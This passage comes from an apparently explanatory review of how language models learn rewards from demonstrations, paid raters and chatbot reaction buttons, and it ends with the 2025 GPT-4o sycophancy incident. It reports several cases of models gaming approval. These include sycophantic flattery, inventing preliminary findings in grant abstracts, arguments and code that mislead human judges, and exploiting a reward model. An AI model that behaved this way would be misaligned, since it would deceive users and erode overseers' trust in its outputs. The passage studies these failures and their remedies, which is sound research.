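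One of their three datasets consists of school mathematics problems with solutions written by people. On these problems, the best version of their method beat fine-tuning by 14 to 16 percentage points for all three models they tried. Across all the datasets, picking the solution with the highest reward out of 16 beat a random pick in 26 of 27 tests, a more consistent result than PARED's. But comparing final answers achieves much of what a verifier does, and essays and emails have no final answers to compare.

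Bou and colleagues also tried their method on text that no program can check. Given the title of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health, their model wrote an abstract, with real abstracts as the demonstrations. Evaluators with biomedical training then tried to identify the generated abstract in a pair containing one real and one generated abstract. They chose wrongly 55% of the time (±9 points), compared with 44% before the model was trained. Five language models made fewer errors as evaluators, choosing wrongly 35% of the time on average.

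As training went on, the model began to base the hypotheses in its abstracts on preliminary findings. It had been given only a title, so it must have made those findings up. Real applicants report results because they have them, but the reward is learned only from the presence of results in good abstracts. This is a more harmful version of the missing information in the hospital records, because the reward encourages the model to invent what the demonstrators knew. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the model and the judge.

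*Right in the Right Way* (2026) reduces this risk on tasks that have a verifier by giving the classifier's reward only to answers that pass verification. The method still needs a moderate number of demonstrations, and its results depend strongly on which features the classifier uses.

### Seven texts or four emails

Fine-tuning alone can work well with a modest number of good examples. *LIMA* (2023) fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations, and people preferred it to DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. A thousand examples is still far more than one person would write to teach a model their own style.

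In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) used fewer than ten demonstrations. Their method, DITTO, briefly fine-tunes the model on the demonstrations, then turns them into comparisons. It assumes that each demonstration is better than anything the model writes for the same prompt, and that the model's later answers are better than its earlier ones. Seven demonstrations, with ten generated answers to each prompt, give 70 comparisons between demonstrations and generated answers. DITTO then adjusts the model directly with the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward is implicit in how much more probable an answer has become since the initial fine-tuning, so nobody can inspect it as they can with PARED.

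In one test, DITTO learned from seven texts by each of 20 authors. GPT-4 judged which method's output sounded most like the author. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons with other methods, while fine-tuning won 65% of its own. In tests with fewer texts, most of the benefit came from the first three texts.

The second test is more informative because the people who gave the demonstrations also judged the results. Sixteen participants each provided four emails, then compared the methods on two new email tasks without knowing which method had produced which text. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons and fine-tuning won 55.5%. GPT-4 won 51.6% when its prompt included the four emails, and 46.9% when participants wrote their own instructions for it. Each figure comes from only 128 judgements. Participants could write their emails by editing a GPT-4 draft, and they typically changed a little under half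 of it, so the demonstrations were partly written by GPT-4. Newer models may imitate examples in a prompt better than GPT-4 did.

DITTO assumes that the person always writes better than the model. This is reasonable for someone's own emails, since they know best how they want to sound. The assumption would be harmful if the person writes worse than the model and wants help with their writing, because DITTO would teach the model to write like them.

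Shaikh and colleagues also found that four demonstrations with DITTO worked better than 500 comparisons between the original model's answers. None of those answers was close to what the person comparing them wanted, so choosing between them revealed little. Matching DITTO would have taken more than 500 comparisons even when the answers came from a model already fine-tuned on the four demonstrations. One of the researchers provided all the demonstrations and comparisons in this test.

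## Studies of the people who rate language models

Developers who fit one reward to the pooled judgements of many paid raters assume that each rater's judgements are stable, that raters are interchangeable, and that their mistakes are random. Researchers can test these assumptions when a dataset includes questions that one person answered twice or that several people each answered once.

### Asking the same person twice

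Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for repeated questions. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful requests to a chatbot are, from 0 to 100. Exact repeats are rare, so the researchers used embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

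Some of these differences may be reasonable. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the two chatbot answers weren't identical. The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these, one prompt is more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and the other asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils.

The other three pairs make the same request in different words. Raters scored the two prompts in a pair within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. The largest gap came from a rater who gave 100 to one request for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. The average scores for the two reactor prompts were 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording shifted the group as well as individuals. In the other two pairs, the averages differed by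 about a point or less, as individual differences cancelled out.

### Four reasons for a changed score

In 44 of the PRISM cases, a person rated an identical answer from the same model twice and gave it scores 15 to 90 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four types.

| Type | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no view to report | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
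| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question |
| Measurement artefact: the person misreads the answer or the task | 4 | A reply that only repeats the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 | A chatbot agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

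The distinction is useful because each type needs a different remedy, but the counts are less informative. The researchers classified cases partly by asking whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about them, so greetings were almost certain to be classified as non-attitudes. They also looked only at scores that had changed, so the counts can't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. Consistency tests also can't identify a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer means "informative".

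Ghafouri and colleagues also report that less consistent raters judge content as less harmful. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected if the prompts had been picked at random from everything that person rated. The more consistent raters, those with a below-median ratio, gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the rest, and the correlation between ratio and harm score was −0.65.

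However, this ratio doesn't measure whether people change their minds. Someone who carefully separates mild requests about self-harm from severe ones gets a high ratio, while someone who gives them all a harm score of 95 gets a low one. The result may partly mean that people who condemn whole topics give higher scores.

The choice of raters can change the verdict on a prompt. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, but 11 also changed when only the less consistent half did. Nobody knows which verdicts were right, and the researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

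One objection is that a richer model of noise could account for all this, with a separate β for each rater and an adjustment for each question. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that such a model would treat the four types as different amounts of the same thing, and that errors leaning towards "harmless" are not ordinary noise. The first reply is convincing, because a low β can't distinguish a rater with no opinion from one whose opinion depends on the wording, and a better question would help only the second rater. The second reply depends on the doubtful measure of consistency.

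Checking for these problems is fairly cheap. One suggested check is to show raters 5–8% of their items again. In a project with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 bill. However, judging an individual rater takes at least 15 to 20 repeats from that person.

### Stable people who disagree

Newer studies include planned repeats but are small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They preferred the same answer as before in 68% of the 75 repeated comparisons, and in 59% of the 29 where they had originally called one answer only slightly better.

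We can use these rates to estimate roughly how often people slip. If someone picks the better answer with probability p, and slips on the two choices are independent, the choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)². A match rate of 68% implies a p of 80%, and 17 out of 29 implies about 71%. Noisily rational choice predicts more slips on close calls.

Other judgements are steadier. The raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scored how similar two answers were, and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. No score moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. But the raters often disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was only 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Raters who are individually consistent but disagree with each other are probably applying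 different standards rather than making random errors.

People can also forget which answer they chose. In the experiment from *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 people compared chatbot answers and then explained their choices on a separate page, which sometimes showed the answer they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of 200 such swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. This is weaker evidence against stable preferences than it seems. The page didn't show the two answers side by side, so the experiment tested memory of a choice, and people who forget a choice might still make it again.

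### Ratings against comparisons

A person who scores answer A above answer B should also pick A when the two appear together. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) checked this on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca, a small model. People scored single answers from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs, with ties allowed.

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Ratings and comparisons give the same verdict | 40.6% |
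| One gives a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| They give opposite winners | 14.2% |

The paper's text puts the disagreement at 58%, though its table implies 59%. Either way, about three quarters of the disagreement involves a tie.

The paper also measures agreement between people, giving half a point when only one of two verdicts is a tie. One person's comparisons agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. Ratings and comparisons, scored the same way, agreed 63.1% of the time. Changing the type of question therefore caused about as much disagreement as changing the rater.

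Whether people rated or compared answers affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those from an older OpenAI model, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the rating-trained model. A developer who tests a model with the same kind of question used in training may therefore overestimate the benefit.

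In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), language models acting as judges preferred the more assertive of two equally good answers when comparing them, but gave both the same score when rating them separately. A larger test with people could use the data from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which includes 31,250 human ratings and comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, with 25 judgements of each pair.

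### How reliable is one rater?

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the reliability of individual raters in two datasets. MultiPref, which Kaufmann and colleagues also used, has 10,461 pairs of answers. The part of HelpSteer2 used in this study has 11,824 pairs, with up to six judgements each. Neither dataset includes correct verdicts, so the method estimates them together with the raters' reliability.

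1. Start with a provisional verdict on every pair: A is better, B is better, or they tie.
2. For each rater, estimate how often they give each label when each verdict is the true one.
3. Recalculate the probability of each verdict, so that raters whose labels are more informative count for more.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates settle.

A rater's reliability is their chance of giving the correct label, averaged over the three possible verdicts. Someone clicking at random would score about 0.33. The average was 0.646 in MultiPref and 0.617 in HelpSteer2. Most people in MultiPref scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and the lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had judged too few pairs for a good estimate. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers grouped judgements by each one's position in the list, and one "rater" may be several people.

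These scores measure agreement with an inferred consensus, so raters with minority preferences will look unreliable even if they know exactly what they want.

The method then gives more weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters agree. At the simplest setting, a pair on which equally reliable raters split three to two gets a weight of 0.51, and a unanimous pair gets 0.88. Huang and colleagues added the weighting to three ways of training a language model directly on comparisons and tried each with two small models. The method improved 32 of 36 benchmark results, 15 of them significantly. With the most common training method and a Llama model, the win rate on a set of hard questions rose from 43.7% to 46.6%.

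Most of that gain came from the new verdicts. The win rate was 45.4% with the verdicts alone and 42.5% with the weights alone. The method classified 29% of the MultiPref pairs as ties and removed them, while ordinary pooling classified only 12% as ties. One lesson for developers is not to force a winner when raters disagree. The gains also show that a richer noise model can be useful without Ghafouri's four types, at least on these automatic benchmarks, which use language models as judges.

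### What more raters can fix

Random errors cancel when a developer averages several raters. If ρ is the reliability of one rater's scores, meaning the share of their variation that reflects real differences between the answers, then the average of n raters has a reliability of

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With a ρ of 0.25, three raters together reach a reliability of 0.5 and nine reach 0.75, which are common thresholds for "moderate" and "good" reliability. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of preferences for text and audio, similarly reports that moderate reliability takes about three times as many ratings and good reliability about nine times as many. Large groups are much more reliable. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people to compare ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers, repeatedly split the data into random halves, and compared the preferences estimated from each half,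 which gave a reliability of about 0.97.

A high figure of this kind can't rule out a shared error, because both halves contain it. Suppose one of two answers is wrong but flattering, and each rater independently prefers it with a fixed probability. The table shows how often a majority will choose it.

| Chance that one rater prefers the wrong answer | 1 rater | 11 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
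| 40% | 40% | 25% | 2% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 98% |

Adding raters makes the right verdict almost certain in the first row and the wrong verdict almost certain in the second. The rows differ in which answer appeals to most people, and adding raters does not change that.

Random errors also do limited damage to a reward model. *Aligning to Illusions* reversed 10% of the labels in a standard dataset at random, and the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average difference in reward between chosen and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving when 16% of the labels were reversed for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs that were closest did much more harm than reversing the 30% that were clearest. But that test resembles a shared bias more than carelessness, because it made all of the labels on the closest pairs wrong,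 whereas a rater who guesses gets about half of them right.

### Agreeable, confident and long answers

Raters seem to prefer answers that agree with the user. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and others analysed comparisons collected by Anthropic and found that raters were more likely to choose answers matching the user's beliefs. Other researchers have found that people approve flawed answers when the answers sound assertive.

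The evidence on whether raters favor longer answers is mixed. The raters in *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared answers of known quality levels, such as excellent and good, and usually preferred the better one. Length could account for about 66% of their success above chance. Bansal and colleagues found no difference in length between preferred and rejected answers, but they had capped answers at 128 tokens, which limited how much the lengths could differ. A longer answer can also be better, so preferring it isn't always an error.

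Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training can turn a slight shared preference into a strong habit. Training with a penalty for straying from the original model ideally multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(t · reward), where t is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose a user states a false belief, and a fraction p of the original model's answers agree with it. If agreeing answers earn δ more reward than the others, the fraction after training is

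p · exp(tδ) / (p · exp(tδ) + 1 − p).

If p is 50% and raters pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model with a β of 1 gives a δ of ln(55/45), or about 0.2.

| Training strength t | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

If raters had preferred the truthful answer by the same margin, the last figure would be 2%. Collecting more comparisons would only make the 55% estimate more precise.

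In practice, rewards vary within each group of answers. When t is small, whether agreement rises or falls depends on which group has the higher average reward. When t is large, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase agreement even if truthful answers score better on average. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. This corrects a bias that the developer has identified and can detect in an answer, so other shared biases would need their own penalties.

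In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), evaluators gave the top rating of 5 to more than 80% of a model's answers after it was trained on feedback, an increase of 48%. In a test about a marketplace, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements.

### More convincing wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a language model on human approval makes people worse at judging its output. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students could run a program and had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct.

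For the passage questions, the researchers trained the model with one of two reward models. The general one had learned from comparisons by chatbot users, and the specific one from people's judgements of similar arguments. For programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests. The table compares people's judgements before and after training, on 250 questions per task.

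| Task | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passage, specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

The model's answers barely became more accurate. On the passages, it learned to select or invent supporting evidence. Its programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually check for. With the specific reward, people did worse than chance.

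In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind the passage experiments. It cut the passages so short during training that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models were never given the passages. A model that can't find the right answer, and isn't rewarded for finding it, can improve only by sounding convincing.

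Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original setup had produced no improvement. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy hardly improved. They didn't repeat the study with people, and they tested only this setting out of the three. In the programming task, the program had shortened about a third of the problems, so that result is also affected, but less.

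The human results still show that people with a few minutes can't reliably spot a persuasive wrong answer, but the experiment no longer shows that ordinary training produces such answers when a model could get the same approval by being right. The risk is greatest where neither the raters nor the reward model can check the facts. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions.

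### Proposed remedies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, treats shared human error as an open research problem. AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda asks whether any of the following would help:

- giving more weight to confident judgements, or to raters whose confidence is usually justified
- pooling several raters' judgements, weighted by confidence
- letting raters discuss an answer before they judge it
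- giving them more time
- finding signs of trustworthiness that a non-expert can recognise
- letting raters question the model
- giving them weaker AI systems as assistants
- having a second copy of the model point out flaws in the first copy's argument.

Huang and colleagues partly tested the first idea. They removed the MultiPref pairs on which raters had reported the least confidence, then trained the Llama model as usual. Its win rate rose from 43.7% to 45.2% on the hard questions but fell from 39.5% to 38.7% on a general benchmark. Their own method did better on both.

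Confidence is a poor guide when a wrong answer is persuasive. In the study by Wen and colleagues, people were more often confident that wrong answers were right after the model had been trained, so weighting their judgments by confidence would have strengthened the error. Pooling judgments has the problem shown in the table of majorities. Discussion could help if one person has noticed the flaw and can explain it, but it could also spread a mistake. More time should help people who have three minutes to check a long passage, but people also missed errors in summaries when they had no time limit, which suggests that more time isn't enough.

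The last three ideas seem more promising for shared errors because they can give raters information they lack. But these ideas also create new ways to mislead raters. AISI points out that people may ignore an assistant or follow it blindly. In earlier experiments at OpenAI, dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or with arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Researchers proposed a form of cross-examination to prevent the use of ambiguous language. Later debate experiments with people didn't use it, and AISI is asking for a new test.

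## Reaction buttons in deployed chatbots

Unlike paid raters, who judge every answer they are assigned, chatbot users judge only the answers they choose to, usually by pressing a thumb or heart button. Most press nothing, but a developer with millions of users still collects many reactions, and these come from people using the chatbot for their own purposes. Meta and OpenAI have both trained models on these reactions.

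### Love reactions at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot on Love reactions, the hearts that users can add to a message by pressing and holding it. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. The researchers chose this signal partly because it correlated with continued use. When the share of messages a new user marked with a heart on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This correlation doesn't establish causation, since people who already enjoy the chatbot are likely both to press the heart and to come back.

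They then trained a classifier to predict whether a message would get a Love reaction (a heart), given up to ten turns of the conversation. A random million messages would contain only about 1,000 hearts, so they used 100,000 messages with a heart and 900,000 without. For a random pair of later messages, one with a heart and one without, the classifier scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time.

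The classifier also predicted how users would react to a new model. The researchers scored the answers of ten model versions to the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions when Meta tested those versions on users. But Meta hadn't trained any of these versions to earn Love reactions, so the correlation might not hold for a model that has learned to maximise the score.

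Next, they trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used weights of 0.7 for the helpfulness reward and 0.3 for the safety reward, but different weights for the Love score. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on Love | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions per million prompts | about 1,000 | about 1,097 (+9.7%) | about 1,280 (+28%) |
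| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The versions differed only in this weight, so the test is good evidence that the weight caused the increase. The size of the smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may send many. The helpfulness score comes from another reward model and has no natural unit, so it is hard to tell how much a drop from 1.53 to 1.28 would matter to a user.

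Training on the Love score most visibly made the chatbot's tone more cheerful. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Both versions trained on the score also asked about half as many follow-up questions and ended conversations more often. Users tend to press the heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The version that gave the score the highest weight overused closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and said goodbye turn after turn when one user typed gibberish.

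The classifier sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals too, because users seldom reward a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. The classifier was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. The researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style, and advised developers to combine it with other checks.

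### Silence as a negative label

The 900,000 messages without a heart went into the training data as negative examples. That is correct if the goal is to predict presses, but it becomes an assumption about people when the prediction serves as a reward. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, express the problem as

Y = Y* · T,

where Y is 1 if the user presses the button, Y* is 1 if the user likes the answer, and T is 1 if the user is inclined to give feedback. A press requires both, so silence doesn't imply dislike.

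Suppose a chatbot sends 100,000 answers to people who chat for company and 100,000 to people with questions about work. Each group likes 80% of the answers it gets. The people chatting for company press the heart on 2 in 1,000 of the answers they like, and the people with work questions press it on 2 in 10,000. An update then makes the chatbot warmer. As a result, the people chatting for company like 90% of their answers, but the people with work questions like only 50% of theirs.

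| | Chatting for company | Questions about work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers liked before the update | 80,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 |
| Hearts before the update | 160 | 16 | 176 |
| Answers liked after the update | 90,000 | 50,000 | 140,000 |
| Hearts after the update | 180 | 10 | 190 |

Before the update, both groups are equally satisfied, but one gives ten times as many hearts as the other. People liked nearly 80% of the answers that go into the training data as negative examples. After the update, hearts rise by 8% while the number of liked answers falls by 12.5%, so a live test that counts hearts would favour the update.

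Differences between topics in how often people press reaction buttons do less harm when training compares only answers to the same prompt. Meta's training generated four answers to each prompt and kept the one with the best score. If everyone who sends a certain prompt presses half as often, all four Love scores halve and their order stays the same. The harm is greater when the answer itself affects how often people press. People may like a farewell no more than a follow-up question, but if they press the heart twice as often when they are leaving, the farewell gets the higher score.

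Wang and colleagues turned the ratings in three datasets of answers into likes and dislikes, then hid some of the likes to simulate satisfied users who press nothing. A reward model that treated silence as dislike explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the true labels. Their own method, which separately estimates whether users like an answer and how likely they are to press a button, explained 31%, 52% and 79%. Its advantage was largest when only 10% of satisfied users pressed. That was the lowest rate they tried, but it is still far above the rate at Meta.

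However, their method can't fully solve the problem. The proof that it is unbiased assumes that it already has correct estimates of how likely people were to like the answer and how likely they were to press if they did, but presses alone reveal only the product of these two probabilities. If an answer gets a heart once in 1,000 times, 80% of people might like it and hardly any of them press, or 1% might like it and a tenth of those press.

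### Who presses the button

A thumbs-down button lets users express dislike, but those who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down may still be unrepresentative of all users. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) argues that users mostly give feedback when an answer delights them or, far more often, when something goes wrong.

Suppose 1,000 conversations, each with a different user, produce 10 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, so 25% of the reactions are positive. If 2% of satisfied users and 6% of dissatisfied users press a button, then 500 users were satisfied. If the rates are instead 1.25% and 15%, the counts are the same, but 800 users were satisfied.

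In Morandi and Viswanathan's simulations, the plain average of the feedback was off from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models with only vague assumptions about response rates were off by 22 to 33 points, while one that started with rough estimates of those rates was off by 4 to 13. A developer could get such estimates by asking a random sample of users whether they were satisfied, as long as most of them answer.

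People who press the buttons may also want different things from those who don't. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users about giving feedback. More than three quarters were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men. This may partly reflect recruitment through social media, technical forums and a paid survey site, so the survey can't show how people who give feedback differ from other users. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that people with limited digital skills or access may be under-represented. They also point out that the buttons encourage quick, individual verdicts of the chatbot's performance and discourage discussion among users.

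### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience shows what can happen when a flawed signal of this kind affects both training and testing. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, trying to please users at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided this was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a rollback to an earlier version on Monday. The rollback took about a day.

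OpenAI's explanation combines facts about the update with judgements about what caused the problem.

| Part of the update | What OpenAI states as fact | What OpenAI only judges likely |
|---|---|---|
| User feedback | The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down | This signal amplified the sycophancy, since user feedback can favour agreeable answers |
| Main reward signal | Training combines several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour | The changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check |
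| Memory and newer data | The update also included changes to both | Each change may have contributed once OpenAI combined them |

The account gives no results for a version without the thumbs signal, so it can't show how much of the sycophancy came from that signal. The explanation is plausible because paid raters also favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in a live test seemed to like it. But such live tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and usage. OpenAI was therefore partly judging the model by the same kind of feedback it had trained on, and users' taste for flattery would have improved the model's results in both training and testing. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off,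 but OpenAI released it because of the positive user results. It later called the release the wrong decision.

In its earlier statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It is doubtful that this alone would have prevented the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that users in the live test were also more likely to come back to the new version every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that the model was too eager to validate users and keep them talking.

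Hill and Valentino-DeVries also give a firmer explanation than OpenAI does, reporting that teams at the company examined the update and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also among those its chief executive, Sam Altman, called too sycophantic, and the thumbs signal that OpenAI added in April can't explain that version's behaviour.

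Other user feedback might explain it. According to a Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. The model was so popular that engineers kept using these signals for later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe. Early versions trained heavily on these signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning.

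### What the companies did next

After the incident, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block a release over concerns about behaviour even when live tests looked good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, released in August 2025, validated users less, and that some users found it colder. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, in a message linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Altman wants to make "better use of user signals".

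Meta became more cautious about training directly on reactions, at least for the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict signals such as whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. In a small study, they found four biases that made these models unsuitable as direct rewards.

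- Users often skip a clarifying question and react only to the final answer, which favours long answers over useful questions.
- They tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and farewells are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict reactions by recognising the use instead of judging the answer.
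- The predictions depend too much on how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation.

Meta now uses the predicted reactions only to help select training examples. The main reward comes from comparisons by trained annotators, whose data the company can control more closely.

That reward can also fail. When Nie and colleagues trained the twelfth version of the model, their reward model scored its answers above the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from users, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. In the live test, the share of users who were active barely changed, and active users engaged 2.9% less. The researchers concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model and now aim to keep the share of answers scored higher below 65%. The 0.95 correlation from Meta's earlier study may therefore not hold once a model is training on the score.

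### Whether users are better off

Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after launching the characters increased engagement in week-long live tests. Because users are assigned at random, such tests are good at measuring what many people do in response to a new model. But someone may use a chatbot more because it helps them or because they find it hard to stop, and counts of messages, visits and hearts don't show which.

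Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, provide evidence that users can approve of answers that don't benefit them. They used automated tools to look for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common type of severe risk appeared in fewer than one in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written and then regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given before they sent the message would have counted in the answer's favour.

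The study mostly measures potential harm, because a single conversation rarely shows what happened afterwards. It also has the same selection problem as the buttons. Risky conversations became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues note that the mix of people giving feedback may have changed.

One safeguard is to apply safety tests before considering user preferences. *SAGE* (2026) describes how the developers of Ash, a mental health chatbot, choose between sets of instructions for the model mainly by how many users return the next day. They first reject any candidate that does worse on tests of safety or sycophancy. Under Meta's weighted sum, by contrast, a high enough Love score could make up for a less helpful answer. Han and colleagues similarly suggest counting the Love score only for answers that already score well on helpfulness.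 Such rules protect users only from problems the developer tests for, and in April 2025 OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy.
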